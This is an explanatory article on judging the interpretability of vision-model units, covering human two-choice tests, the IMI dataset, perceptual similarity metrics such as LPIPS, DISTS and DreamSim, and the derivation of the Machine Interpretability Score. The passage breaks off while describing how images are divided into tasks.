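# Perceptual similarity metrics as automated judges of feature interpretability, and how well they match people

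## Units, their strongest images and the human test of interpretability

A perceptual similarity metric is a function that takes two images and returns a number meant to match how alike people find them. Since 2023 researchers have used these metrics to judge whether a single component inside a vision model responds to something a person can understand, a task that used to need paid human participants. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network through its internal parts.

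A vision model turns an image into an output, such as the label "goldfinch", by passing it through a stack of layers, each containing many components that respond to different things in the image. GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier that is small by present standards, has roughly 7,000 of these components. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) examined more than 70 million across 835 models, an average of about 84,000 per model. Whether a component is understandable depends on people as much as on the network, so the accepted way to find out has been to show people images and count how often they answer correctly.

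Early automated checks, made without people, had a poor record. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared three methods of explaining a classifier's decisions. The study masked pixels and measured how accurately people and the classifier identified what was left. Human accuracy separated the three methods, but the classifier's accuracy fell irregularly as the mask grew and gave no clear ranking. This result counts against scores built from a classifier's own predictions. A similarity metric fitted to human judgements is a different kind of score and needs its own comparison with human answers.

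### Units and their strongest images

A unit is one internal quantity of a network that researchers score on its own. In a convolutional network, it is usually a channel, which is the grid of numbers produced by sliding a small filter across the image. The numbers are high where the filter's pattern occurs, and their average is the unit's activation for that image. In other architectures, a unit can be a single neuron. It can also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons.

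To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by the unit's activation. A common source is ImageNet, a labelled dataset with about a million training images. The top-ranked photographs are the unit's strongest images. Even if they all show birds, the unit may well detect something else, because photographs rarely contain one visual feature in isolation. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers, whose strongest images would also show birds, along with beaks, claws, greenery and blue sky.

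To avoid this problem, researchers use feature visualisation, which means synthesising an image that activates the unit instead of searching for a photograph. They start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, adjust all the pixels to raise it, and repeat this thousands of times. For the feather unit, the ideal result is a texture of feathers with no bird. In practice, this procedure alone produces something close to noise, so researchers add constraints that make the image smoother or more natural-looking. Some of what appears in the finished image therefore comes from the constraints and not from the unit.

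A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, such as feathers, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features to represent than units uses the same unit for several features. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the hope of separating these features. It converts a layer's activations into a larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any given image, and reconstructs the original activations from those few. If this works as intended, the cat-and-car unit is replaced by two units, one for each concept. The new units also have strongest images, so the same tests apply to them.

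### The two-choice test

A row of a unit's strongest images may look meaningful only to the researcher who chose it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured interpretability instead of relying on that impression. They adapted forward simulation, a test that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, in which people are given an explanation of a model and an input and try to predict what the model will do. Earlier studies of this kind had looked at a model's final decisions. Borowski's group tested the intermediate units of GoogLeNet (which they call Inception V1), using photographs as the explanation in some trials.

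1. The experimenters choose a unit and sort the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set by how strongly each one activates it.
2. They take nine explanation images from the top of the list (the positive ones) and nine from the bottom (the negative ones), and place the two groups on opposite sides of the screen.
3. They take one further image from each end. These are the query images, and they appear in the middle without labels.
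4. The participant picks the query image that they believe activates the unit strongly, by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3 beside it. There is no time limit.
5. The screen then shows which answer was correct.

Psychologists call this design a two-alternative forced choice, shortened here to "two-choice test". Someone who guesses will be right half the time. A unit's human interpretability score (HIS) is the share of correct answers for that unit, and a model's score is the average over its units.

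Participants need little prior knowledge. Borowski's group told those without a technical background that a computer program had "favorite images" and "non-favorite images", and asked them which of the two images in the middle would also be a favorite. To catch inattentive participants, the group included trials where one query image was an exact copy of an explanation image.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel point out that participants can get a trial right in two ways. They can spot what the positive images have in common and choose the query that shares it, or spot what the negative images have in common and choose the query that lacks it. Some of Borowski's participants described the second strategy in interviews after the experiment, and three of them stressed how much the negative images had mattered to their decisions. If a unit's weakest images all show open water while its strongest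 images have no clear pattern, a participant who avoids the water will score well without knowing what activates the unit. A high HIS therefore does not guarantee that the strongest images share a pattern people can recognise.

In the first experiment, ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, judged 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as explanation images, 82% with feature visualisations, and close to chance with no explanation images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. By that measure, the photographs added about 40 percentage points. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, on the trials they got right, 3.7 seconds faster on average.

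A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied how many images people saw. With nine positive and nine negative images, the gap widened to 91% for photographs against 72% for visualisations. With one positive image and no negative ones, it was 73% against 64%. Participants with expertise did no better than those without it, so researchers could later recruit from the general public.

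Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline, but they outperformed the visualisations. One objection is that the query images are also photographs, which gives photographs an advantage as explanations. The reply is that people want to understand how a model behaves on natural inputs, so a method that explains this less well than a handful of examples is of little use, even if it isolates a purer feature. This seems right for predicting responses to photographs. But a visualisation might still be better at showing whether a unit responds to feathers or to birds, which the test doesn't ask participants to distinguish.

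The group also looked at individual units, but each had only ten answers, so the pattern is tentative. Easy units had explanation images with clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs versus humans or round things versus angular ones. Difficult units had very diverse explanation images, a common element that matched no familiar concept, or a decisive detail as small as an eye. The experimenters report that on some trials they were surprised by a correct choice and could not explain how the participant had made it.

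### What a correct answer establishes

A correct answer shows that a person can distinguish images at opposite ends of a unit's range after seeing examples of both, but not that the person could put the difference into words. For example, a participant who thinks the feather unit responds to birds will choose correctly on nearly every trial, despite being wrong about the unit.

Other researchers separately measure how well people can name concepts. In one task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants write a short description of a feature and rate their confidence in it. A model that places text and images in a common space then scores the description by its average similarity to nine images of the feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has four people and two AI models describe what sets of generated images share, for 100 sparse autoencoder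 features, and then checks how far the descriptions agree. A unit might do well on the two-choice test and badly on both of these if, for example, it responds to a texture that people recognise but have no word for.

The test also does not measure what a unit does for the model. Trials do not involve the network's output, so a unit with a perfect score might hardly influence the label the model assigns. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ari Morcos and others which suggests that easily understood units are less important to a network. In 2021, some members of Borowski's team came closer to testing cause and effect by asking participants to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation, but this task did not measure the unit's effect on the model's output either.

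Borowski's group chose query images from the far ends of the activation range because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, an upper bound on how helpful the explanations are. Most images that a network processes lie somewhere in the middle of that range, and scores fall sharply when the query images are less extreme.

### The ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset

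Borowski's experiments covered one network and 33 people in a laboratory. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the test on nine models, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The resulting dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), became the benchmark for later automated scores.

The nine models differ in size, design and training data. GoogLeNet is the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), and ConvNeXt-B is the largest, with 89 million. The others are several ResNet variants, a DenseNet and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Most of the models were trained on ImageNet alone, but two were first trained on 400 million captioned images from the web with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to text. One ResNet was trained to resist adversarial examples,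 which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier.

For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected answers from 30 people per unit. The answers covered several sets of images per unit, with three people judging each set, so that no unit's score depended on a single picture. Each participant completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials with five obvious ones mixed in. The researchers discarded responses from anyone who missed more than one of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or clicked the same position more than nine times out of ten. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units, and 76,000 passed every check.

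The researchers reworded the question slightly so that participants needed no notion of a network or a unit. They had to say which image in the centre better matched the references on the right. This is a judgement of visual resemblance, so a similarity function could plausibly replace the participant, as it does in the Machine Interpretability Score of 2024.

Thirty answers per unit are enough to compare models but rather few for scoring a single unit. If the true rate of correct answers for a unit is 80%, chance alone gives its measured score a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues knew this and chose thirty as a compromise between precision and cost. Any unit-by-unit comparison between an automated score and IMI is therefore a comparison with noisy measurements.

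Collecting more answers would have been expensive. The experiment cost around 12,000 US dollars, or some 16 dollars per unit, including pay for rejected work and the repeats under other conditions. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet would cost about 25,000 dollars. Testing the 70 million units of the later study would have cost more than one billion dollars.

### Larger models, same scores

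Zimmermann and colleagues had reasons to expect that bigger models would be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on features that people also use. Having more units also reduces the need for several features to share one.

The results supported neither reason. With photographs as explanation images, all nine models scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. ConvNeXt and the plain vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it had no relation to the human scores for photographs, and its relation to the scores for feature visualisations was, if anything, negative. Visualisations were again less helpful than photographs for every model the researchers tested with both, including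 the robust ResNet, although its visualisations helped people more than the ordinary ResNet's did.

The nine models covered a wide range of training data, from about a million images to 400 million, but a much narrower range of sizes. The largest had 89 million parameters, only 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. The researchers could not test the largest vision model of the day, which had 22 billion, because its makers had not released it. They thought larger models were unlikely to change the result, but the nine models support that only as an extrapolation. Within the range tested, larger models and datasets did not by themselves bring more understandable units.

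Interpretability varied much more between units in the same model than between models. Nearly everyone could understand some units, while participants could only guess at others. A unit's depth in the network explained little of this variation, except in the two CLIP models, where units in later layers tended to score higher. If a measure that takes little compute could predict which units people find easy, researchers would not need to pay participants to judge them.

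Zimmermann and colleagues tried two candidates, both computed from the unit's activations alone. The first was local contrast. A channel produces a grid of activations over the image, and a person might find it easier to see what the unit responds to if the high values cluster in one spot than if they spread across the whole image. The rank correlations with human scores, one for each convolutional network, lay between −0.24 and 0.14, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

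The second candidate was sparseness. The researchers reasoned that a unit which rarely activates probably responds to something specific, and that specific things are easier to recognise. They measured sparseness both as the share of grid positions where the activation was zero or below, averaged over images, and as the share of images where every position was zero or below. Both measures were at most weakly related to how well people did.

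Contrast and sparseness both failed, but another statistic of a unit's activations might still work. These two describe how strongly, where and how often a unit activates. The participants saw only photographs, and neither statistic measures whether the photographs that activate a unit look alike.

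## How a similarity function compares two images

The simplest way for a program to compare two images is to subtract each pixel in one from the pixel at the same place in the other, square the differences and average them. The result, the mean squared error, is zero for identical images and rises as the pixels diverge. It was the standard measure of image quality for more than fifty years, as Ding, Ma and colleagues note in *Image Quality Assessment* (2020). Engineers often use a rescaled form, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR).

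The measure is unreliable when an image shifts slightly. To see this, we can compare a row of eight pixels from a finely striped pattern with two alternatives, writing black as 0 and white as 1.

| Row | Pixels | Error against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original stripes | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Same stripes, one pixel over | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 |
| Plain grey | ½ ½ ½ ½ ½ ½ ½ ½ | 0.25 |

A person would call the first two rows the same pattern, but every pixel has flipped from one extreme to the other, so the error is as large as it can be. A blank grey row has only a quarter of that error. Moving the camera by a few pixels has a similar effect on photographs of grass, fur or feathers, which are full of fine detail.

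Ding's group measured the effect on 779 distorted photographs that people had already rated for quality. They shifted the undistorted originals sideways by 5% and compared each pair again. They reused the existing ratings, assuming that so small a shift would not change them. PSNR's rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.16. The correlation for the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, fell from 0.95 to 0.17.

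One solution is to compare patterns instead of pixels. Suppose each row's pixels are replaced with the seven differences between neighbours, ignoring the sign. Both striped rows become seven 1s and the grey row becomes seven 0s, so the shifted stripes now match the original exactly. These differences form a simple feature map, which records where a pattern (here, an edge) occurs. The channels of a convolutional network are also feature maps, but the network learns its filters from data. All the functions below use the activations of a pretrained network, so researchers who score units this way use one neural network to examine another.

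### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Some networks summarise a whole image as a single list of numbers, usually several hundred of them. This list is an embedding, and the network that produces it is an encoder. If the encoder works well, images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

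$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

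Suppose a reference image has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and a second image has (1, 2, 2). The products of their matching entries are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Both vectors have length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A third image with the embedding (2, −2, 1) also has length 3, but its products with the reference add up to 4, so its cosine is about 0.44. The second image is therefore more similar to the reference than the third. Doubling all the second image's entries would not change its cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions. Many papers use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, or about 0.11 for the second image and 0.56 for the third.

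Researchers test similarity functions on triplets like this one. They show people a reference and two candidates, ask which candidate is more similar to the reference, and count how often the function gives the smaller distance to the candidate people chose. As in the two-choice test, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Comparing feature maps: LPIPS and DISTS

The first of these functions to come into wide use was Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built on existing image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG. It takes two images and returns a distance:

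1. Run both images through the classifier and keep the feature maps from several layers (five in AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each position in a layer, treat the values of all the channels as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Subtract the two images' vectors at the same position, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

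In symbols, with ŷ for the scaled vectors, *w* for the weights, and *H* and *W* for the height and width of layer *l*:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

If every weight is 1, the third step gives twice the cosine distance at that position. LPIPS is therefore close to an average of many cosine comparisons, one for each position in the image.

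Only the weights come from human judgements. Zhang's group cut 64-by-64-pixel patches from photographs, made two damaged versions of each using blur, noise, compression, warping or the output of a neural network, and asked people on Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. Their dataset, BAPPS, holds 484,000 judgements. The group kept the classifier fixed and fitted one weight per channel, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. Fitting set about half of the AlexNet weights to zero.

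Across six test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of human answers, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 63.1% for SSIM. No function could reach 100%, because people often disagreed about these patches. If four out of five people choose the left patch, a function that also chooses it scores 80%, while a person who answers in the same proportions as the group agrees with 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers on average. By this calculation, the human score on BAPPS was 73.9%.

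Little of the improvement came from the human judgements. AlexNet's features with equal weights reached 68.9% agreement, while a network with random weights reached 64.3%, so most of the gain came from training on images for another purpose. When Zhang's group used the judgements to adjust the whole network, agreement rose on the kinds of image damage it had been trained on but fell on the output of real image-processing software, from 65.3% to 64.3% for AlexNet.

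LPIPS still compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. Deeper layers summarise larger regions, which softens the effect of a small shift: its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 in the test where PSNR fell to 0.16. But two photographs of different parts of the same gravel path have no pebbles in matching places, however alike they look. Ding and colleagues designed Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS) for such cases. It uses VGG feature maps from five layers, plus the image's own colour channels, and compares each pair of maps in two ways. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the two terms are:

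$$\text{texture}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\qquad \text{structure}=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here μ is the average of a map over the whole image, σ² is its variance, and σ*xy* is the covariance of the two maps, which is high when they rise and fall in the same places. Only the structure term depends on position. If a filter for round edges is equally active on average in both gravel photographs, the texture term equals 1 wherever the pebbles lie. DISTS takes a weighted sum of both terms over all the maps and subtracts it from 1 to get a distance.

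To check that averages alone can capture a texture, Ding's group started from a random image and adjusted it until its 1,475 averages matched those of a photograph. The result looked like the same texture. They then fitted the weights to human quality ratings for 81 photographs, each with 25 types of damage at five levels. They also fitted them to pairs of patches from one texture, which needed no human ratings because the distance between such patches should be small.

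The DISTS design worked on textures. When ten people ranked altered versions of ten textures by similarity to the original, DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.91 with their rankings, against 0.39 for LPIPS. The two metrics did equally well on BAPPS, although only LPIPS had been trained on that dataset. It is less clear which is better on ordinary damaged photographs. On TID2013, a standard set of rated images, Ding and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 for DISTS and 0.67 for LPIPS, but *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.79 for DISTS and 0.84 for LPIPS. Ding's group used the VGG version of LPIPS, and at least some of Fu's tests used the AlexNet version, which may explain the reversal.

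In nearly all these tests, people compared a picture with an altered copy of itself. The images that activate a unit most strongly are different photographs, often with nothing in the same position, so good agreement with people on altered copies is only weak evidence that a function can compare these photographs as a person would.

### Whole-image encoders and DreamSim

Encoders allow a more direct comparison, in which each image becomes one embedding and the similarity score is the cosine between the two embeddings. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. DINO trains on images alone and learns to give different crops of a photograph similar embeddings. DINOv2 is its successor. None of them trains on human similarity judgements, so any agreement with people is a by-product of their training.

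Fu and colleagues wanted to know how well such embeddings capture similarities in pose, viewpoint, layout and the number of objects, which lie between pixel-level damage and broad categories. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100,000 triplets of images. All three images in a triplet came from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. People on Mechanical Turk then chose which of two images in a triplet was more similar to the third, the reference. Over ten rounds, the group dropped a triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. The remaining 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven unanimous votes each, make up the NIGHTS dataset. Collecting the votes cost less than 5,000 dollars.

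The group also checked the triplet choices against a task that leaves less room for interpretation. Participants saw images for half a second each and had to say whether two of them were identical. Functions that agreed well with people on the triplets also tended to do well on this task, which suggests that the triplet choices reflect more than what people deliberately chose to attend to.

DreamSim, the function they trained on this data, joins the embeddings of three encoders (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP) into one vector and compares images by cosine distance. Training adjusts the encoders through small add-on matrices, which amount to about 0.67% of their parameters. For each triplet, the penalty is

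$$\max(0,\;0.05-(d_{\text{rejected}}-d_{\text{chosen}}))$$

so it disappears once the candidate that people rejected is at least 0.05 farther from the reference than the one they chose. With the distances of 0.11 and 0.56 from the earlier example, the penalty is zero if people chose the nearer image. If they chose the other one, it is about 0.49, and training pulls the chosen image closer and pushes the rejected one away.

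The table gives the agreement that Fu and colleagues measured on triplets they had held back from training.

| Function | What it compares | Human data in training | Agreement on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixels | None | 57.1% |
| SSIM | Small windows of pixels | None | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | Feature maps, place by place | Choices between damaged patches | 70.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | One embedding | None | 83.1% |
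| DISTS | Averages and covariances of feature maps | Quality ratings | 86.0% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | One embedding | None | 90.1% |
| DreamSim's three encoders before tuning | Joined embeddings | None | 90.8% |
| DreamSim | Joined embeddings | NIGHTS choices | 96.2% |

DreamSim's 96.2% should be read with caution because DreamSim had trained on triplets of the same kind, and the other functions had not. The filtering also removed four-fifths of the original triplets, including every one on which people were known to disagree, so the figure measures how well DreamSim matches people when they agree with each other. It isn't comparable with the 69.8% for LPIPS on BAPPS, where people themselves scored only 73.9%.

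NIGHTS is also limited because the images in each triplet belong to one category and differ in appearance. Tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with people on THINGS, a dataset about which categories people consider alike. Judging a unit that responds to dogs of any breed in any setting is more like the THINGS task, so a function tuned to pose and colour may do worse for such a unit than the original encoder.

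A more capable encoder does not reliably give a better similarity function. Zhang's group concluded in 2018 that features that classify better also match human similarity judgements better. Later work found that this stops being true for strong classifiers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites that result in questioning whether a similarity function needs deep features at all. In Fu's tests, the largest CLIP encoder (81.8%) did slightly worse than a smaller one (83.1%). For the same reason, DINO's 90.1% is weak evidence about DINOv2, which Fu's group did not test.

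Tuning on human choices can also make an encoder worse at tasks other than judging similarity. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations* tuned several encoders on NIGHTS, including CLIP, DINO and DINOv2. The tuned versions improved on a range of standard vision tasks but lost accuracy on some natural-image tasks where the originals had been strong.

### One triplet, different answers

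In one example, the reference is a pencil sketch of a church and the two candidates are photographs. The first shows the same kind of object as the sketch, a church, but under a blue sky. The second shows an unrelated object against a white background, and shares the sketch's colours and much of its empty space.

Fu and colleagues used similarity functions to search a collection of photographs for matches to sketches. LPIPS, DISTS and DINO tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds. OpenCLIP and DreamSim more often returned photographs of the sketched object, such as a church, although DreamSim also sometimes returned photographs with pale backgrounds.

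The group also looked for this pattern in 10,000 random triplets of ordinary photographs. They counted how often each function selected the candidate whose overall colours were closer to the reference:

- LPIPS: 65%
- DISTS: 63%
- DreamSim: 58%
- DINO: 56%
- OpenCLIP: 54%

By this measure, LPIPS depends on colour the most and OpenCLIP hardly at all. DreamSim is between them, and gives more weight to foreground objects than to backgrounds such as sky or road. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) calls this tendency a "foreground clarity bias", meaning that flaws in a prominent object raise the distance more than flaws behind it.

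Not all of these disagreements are errors. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, a question with no correct answer until someone says whether colour or shape matters. The choice of function can likewise decide a unit's score. Suppose a unit responds to plain blue backgrounds, and its strongest images show aeroplanes, kites and gulls. A function that depends on colour will rate these images as alike, and one that depends on the kind of object will not, although a person would see the blue at once. For a unit that responds to dogs in varied settings, the object-based function would rate the images as alike and the colour-based one would not. How closely an automated score follows human answers about units may therefore depend on which function it uses.

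### Newer tests and known weaknesses

The agreement figures above date from 2018 to 2023. Researchers have since tested the same functions under harder conditions and on other kinds of images.

Similarity functions fail most severely under adversarial changes. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, altered the reference image in NIGHTS triplets by at most 4 steps out of 255 in any colour value, choosing the change that would most disturb the function's answer. DINO's agreement with people fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and that of an open-source CLIP encoder fell from 85.1% to zero. These scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing because the attack searches for a change that reverses the answer, and it found one for nearly every triplet. DreamSim has the same weakness. In a test that detects unsafe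 images by their similarity to known examples, its accuracy fell from more than 90% on unaltered images to less than 40% under a somewhat larger attack.

Croce's group also found a partial remedy in training encoders on deliberately altered images. One version required the embedding of an altered image to stay close to that of the original. One of their small CLIP encoders then matched people's judgements on 91.0% of unaltered triplets, up from 85.1%, and on 79.1% of attacked ones. The gain on unaltered images is more surprising, because training for robustness usually lowers accuracy and this training used no human similarity judgements. DINOv2 improved in the same way. The protection was much weaker on BAPPS, where robust encoders matched people's judgements on only about 14% to 24% of attacked triplets.

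How much adversarial attacks matter for interpretability depends on where the images come from. Nobody has tampered with the photographs in ImageNet, so attacks aren't a concern for scores computed from them. But researchers optimise the pixels of feature visualisations much as an attacker does, so the concern applies to those images. It would also apply if someone trained a vision model to raise its own similarity-based score, because the score could go up without any change that a person would notice.

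DreamSim does well in tests of small shifts and textures, the two cases where pixel comparison fails. *MS-GS* (2025), a study of 3D scene reconstruction, found that an offset of a few pixels made PSNR and SSIM drop steeply while DreamSim barely changed. When the researchers added blur, DreamSim declined steadily, as it should. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with 10,000 pairs of an original crop and a generated one. DreamSim rated the original pairs as closer more consistently than LPIPS or even DISTS, which Ding's group had built for textures. The researchers assumed, without asking them, that people would also find the original pairs closer, so this is weaker evidence than the human rankings Ding and colleagues collected.

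Other recent work questions whether one score per image pair is enough. *CLPIPS* (2026), which adapts LPIPS to individual users, cites a 2025 finding that existing metrics agree only moderately with human rankings when people try to recreate an image by writing prompts. One user may care more about composition and another about colour, but LPIPS gives both users the same score.

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), annotators judged image triplets by a named aspect, and the paper's similarity function, TPIPS, takes that aspect as a text prompt along with the images. Naming the aspect supplies the missing information and resolves cases like the red circle. TPIPS came considerably closer to the human answers than earlier methods did.

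Participants in the two-choice test can learn which aspect to compare from the images alone. If nine positive images share only a blue background, participants can see that blue matters, whereas LPIPS and DreamSim compare every pair by the same fixed standard. A text prompt could specify the aspect, but to write it, a researcher would already need to know what the unit responds to.

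## Turning the human test into a calculation

A program can answer the two-choice test if it has a function that rates how alike two images are. It compares each query image with each explanation image, so a trial with two queries, nine positive images and nine negative ones gives 36 similarities. Researchers then have to decide how to combine these into one choice, and how to combine the choices from many trials into a score for the unit.

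### Picking the query with the closest match

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed a simple rule that uses only the nine positive images, *x*₁ to *x*₉. For each query image *q*, it takes the greatest similarity to any of the nine:

$$\text{match}(q)=\max_{k=1,\dots,9}\ \text{sim}(q,x_k)$$

The program picks the query with the higher value. Suppose one query shows an owl, whose similarities to the nine images range from 0.2 to 0.7, and the other shows a car, whose similarities range from 0.1 to 0.4. The program compares the highest similarities, 0.7 and 0.4, and picks the owl. A unit's accuracy is the share of trials in which the program picks the strongly activating query.

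Klindt's group used three similarity functions. One compared the images' average colours, one was LPIPS, and one gave 1 to pairs of images from the same category and 0 to all other pairs. To find out whether the LPIPS version could replace people, they ran it on trials that participants had already answered for a ResNet-50 and checked whether it chose the same images. In the network's earlier layers, agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so the group did the rest of the analysis on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories.

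The program was right more often on directions in activation space found by clustering than on single neurons, whichever similarity function it used. The gain was largest with colour and smallest with category labels, so some of it may have come simply from the clustering grouping images of similar colour.

The group found that accuracy was "often at ceiling". A unit that barely passes every trial and one that passes every trial easily both get 100%, so the score cannot separate them. Accuracy also took more computation than the group's other measure, which rates how alike a unit's strongest images are. They kept the simulated test as a check on that measure. Choosing less extreme query images lowered the accuracy, but this changes the test as well as the spread of the scores.

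The closest-match rule also ignores the negative images, which participants in the human test often relied on. Because one good match is enough, the rule scores polysemantic units leniently. If a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, a single cat among the nine positive images can give a cat query as high a value as it would get for a unit that responds only to cats.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

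Klindt then developed a new rule with Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, who had both worked on the human experiments. The rule uses both sets of explanation images and gives a probability instead of a right or wrong answer. Zimmermann and colleagues call the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). Its similarity function, *f*, is the cosine similarity of two images' DreamSim embeddings.

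The calculation starts by measuring how similar a query image *q* is to a set *E* of *K* explanation images. The definition allows any way of combining the *K* similarities, and the researchers chose the mean:

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e)$$

Each task has a strongly activating query *q*⁺, a weakly activating query *q*⁻, a positive set *E*⁺ and a negative set *E*⁻. For each query, the program subtracts its similarity to the negative set from its similarity to the positive set:

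$$\Delta_+=s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)$$

$$\Delta_-=s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)$$

If Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, the strong query is the better match for the positive images and the program has solved the task. To record how clearly it has done so, the researchers pass the margin between the two through a sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big)$$

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives 0.5, the same as guessing, and larger margins give values closer to 1. The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises. The MIS is the average of *p* over *N* tasks for the same unit:

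$$\text{MIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

We can see what the margin measures by rearranging its four terms:

$$\Delta_+-\Delta_-=\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket is positive when the strong query looks more like the positive images than the weak query does. The second is positive when the weak query looks more like the negative images than the strong query does. These match the two strategies human participants can use. For the unit whose weakest images all show open water, the first bracket would be near zero but the second could still be large. The MIS, like the human score, can therefore be high even when the strongest images have no common pattern.

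Subtracting also removes differences that have nothing to do with the unit. For example, a cluttered photograph may resemble almost everything. If this adds 0.2 to all its similarities, both terms in its Δ rise by 0.2 and Δ stays the same. Under the closest-match rule, the photograph could be chosen simply because its similarities are high.

Using the mean instead of the maximum penalizes polysemantic units more. Suppose five of the nine positive images show cats and four show cars, and a cat query has a similarity of 0.8 to each cat and 0.1 to each car. Its maximum similarity is 0.8, the same as for a pure cat unit, but its mean is 0.49. The program will probably still choose correctly, but with a smaller margin and so a lower probability.

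Fu's group defined DreamSim as a distance, so anyone computing the MIS has to subtract it from 1 to get a similarity. Otherwise every margin changes sign, and the clearest units get the lowest scores.

### Dividing the images into tasks

Zimmermann and colleagues used 20 tasks per unit because earlier human studies had used up to 20. Each task has nine explanation images per side, as in the human test, so *N* = 20 and *K* = 9. The program builds the tasks as follows:

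1. Rank the images in ImageNet's training set by how strongly they activate the unit.
2. Take the *N*(*K* + 1) = 200 images at the top of the ranking and the 200 at the bottom.
3. At each end, set aside the 180 most extreme images as explanation images. The remaining 20 become query images.
4. Spread the 180 evenly over the tasks by activation level, so that each task gets a similar mix of more and less extreme images.

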